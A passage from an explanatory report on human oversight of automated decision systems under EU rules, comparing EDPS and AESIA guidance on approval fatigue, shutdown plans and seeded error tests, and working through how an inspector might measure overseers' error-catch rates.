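The EU's own data protection watchdog accepts most of this criticism. The EDPS paper lists flawed assumptions about oversight, including the belief that a person can make up for a bad system. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), which followed in May, says that if a system needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm, the organisation shouldn't put it into use until it has fixed the system.

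That answers Green's second objection in principle, but the checklist is only a self-assessment tool for EU institutions and is explicitly not a test of legal compliance. Its most useful items concern working conditions for overseers. Overseers should have a maximum workload per shift, no other tasks while they review, and authority to stop the whole system without fear of reprisal. After a failure, the organisation should look for the root cause instead of a scapegoat.

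Spain's AI regulator, AESIA, gives more conventional advice. For high-risk uses, AESIA (2025) usually recommends that a person approve every action before it takes effect, even if there are many, and advises against relying on review afterwards. In its example, a doctor must validate each dose from an insulin pump.

This would be unworkable for many real devices. Automated insulin systems commonly adjust the dose every five minutes, or 288 times a day. A doctor with 20 patients would have to approve one adjustment every 15 seconds, day and night. A hard limit on the dose or an alarm for unusual readings would protect the patients better. AESIA's example is only illustrative, but the advice behind it doesn't account for approval fatigue.

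The guide's advice on halting is sounder. Every system needs a way to switch it off immediately and a plan to keep the service going. For an insulin pump, the plan matters as much as the switch, because a patient who gets no insulin is not safe. The pump could fall back on a steady rate the doctor set in advance.

AESIA and the EDPS differ on when to use seeded tests, which plant deliberate errors. AESIA wants providers to build in a "forced error" mode that produces wrong outputs, for use only in test environments, since a deliberate error in live use could cause a real one. The EDPS checklist recommends inserting anomalies regularly wherever this won't affect individuals or the operators' performance. Airport X-ray software already does something similar by adding pictures of fictional weapons to the images of real bags, then telling screeners whether they caught them.

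AESIA's caution is reasonable where an approval takes effect immediately. But people who know they are being tested will probably be more alert than usual, so a test environment shows overseers' ability rather than their usual performance. A live test is safe if the software blocks the seeded case from taking effect, as in Anthropic's study of permission prompts.

A European standard on logging, transparency and human oversight may eventually settle such details. AESIA's guide refers to a draft, prEN 18229-1, that was still under development in December 2025. A provider that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply with the legal requirements the standard covers. If this one requires only an override button and a training manual, many providers will supply just those. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* argues that deployers should also continually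 check whether human control works, because oversight that fails can leave people worse off.

### What an inspector could measure

The EDPS checklist and AESIA's guide between them suggest enough measurements for a serious inspection.

| Question | Measurement | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Can staff stop the system? | Time from the order to a full halt in an unannounced drill, and the state the system ends up in | Whether anyone would give the order in time |
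| Do they have time to think? | Cases per shift and seconds per case | Whether they use the time |
| Do they ever disagree? | How often they override the system, and how often two overseers reach different answers | Whether the overrides are right |
| Do they catch errors? | Share of seeded errors that they reject | Whether they catch kinds of error that nobody seeded |

The override rate is the easiest of these to collect. But a low rate is ambiguous, as was the Spanish officers' 95% agreement with VioGén. DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026) also notes this ambiguity. To interpret a low rate, an inspector has to know how often the system was wrong.

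The records can supply this if they show both what the system proposed and what the person finally decided, as AESIA recommends. Suppose a benefits office handled 10,000 recommendations in six months and staff overrode 200 of them. The inspector has independent experts re-examine 100 of the overridden cases and 400 of the accepted ones. They find that staff were right in 70 of the 100 overrides, and that 12 of the 400 accepted recommendations were wrong.

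When the sample results are scaled up, staff corrected about 140 errors and missed about 294 (3% of the 9,800 accepted cases), so they caught 32% of about 434 errors. They also replaced about 60 good recommendations with bad decisions. Because the sample of accepted cases is small, the true catch rate could be between about 22% and 45%, even if the estimate for the overrides is exact. The experts also need information beyond the office's own file.

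The checklist suggests sampling, for example, 10% of decisions, including both favourable and unfavourable ones. A random 10% of this office's decisions would contain only about 20 overrides, too few to judge. It is better to sample overridden and accepted cases separately, as here, and to take extra cases from groups for whom the system may work badly.

Article 14 requires that people can "effectively" oversee a high-risk system but sets no minimum catch rate, so it is unclear whether 32% would be lawful. The answer should depend on how much harm the missed errors cause. Missing two thirds of errors might be tolerable if each one delays a small payment by a day, but not if each one leaves a family unable to pay its rent. An inspector could ask the office to state in advance what catch rate it needs and at what point it would suspend the system, then compare those figures with the results.
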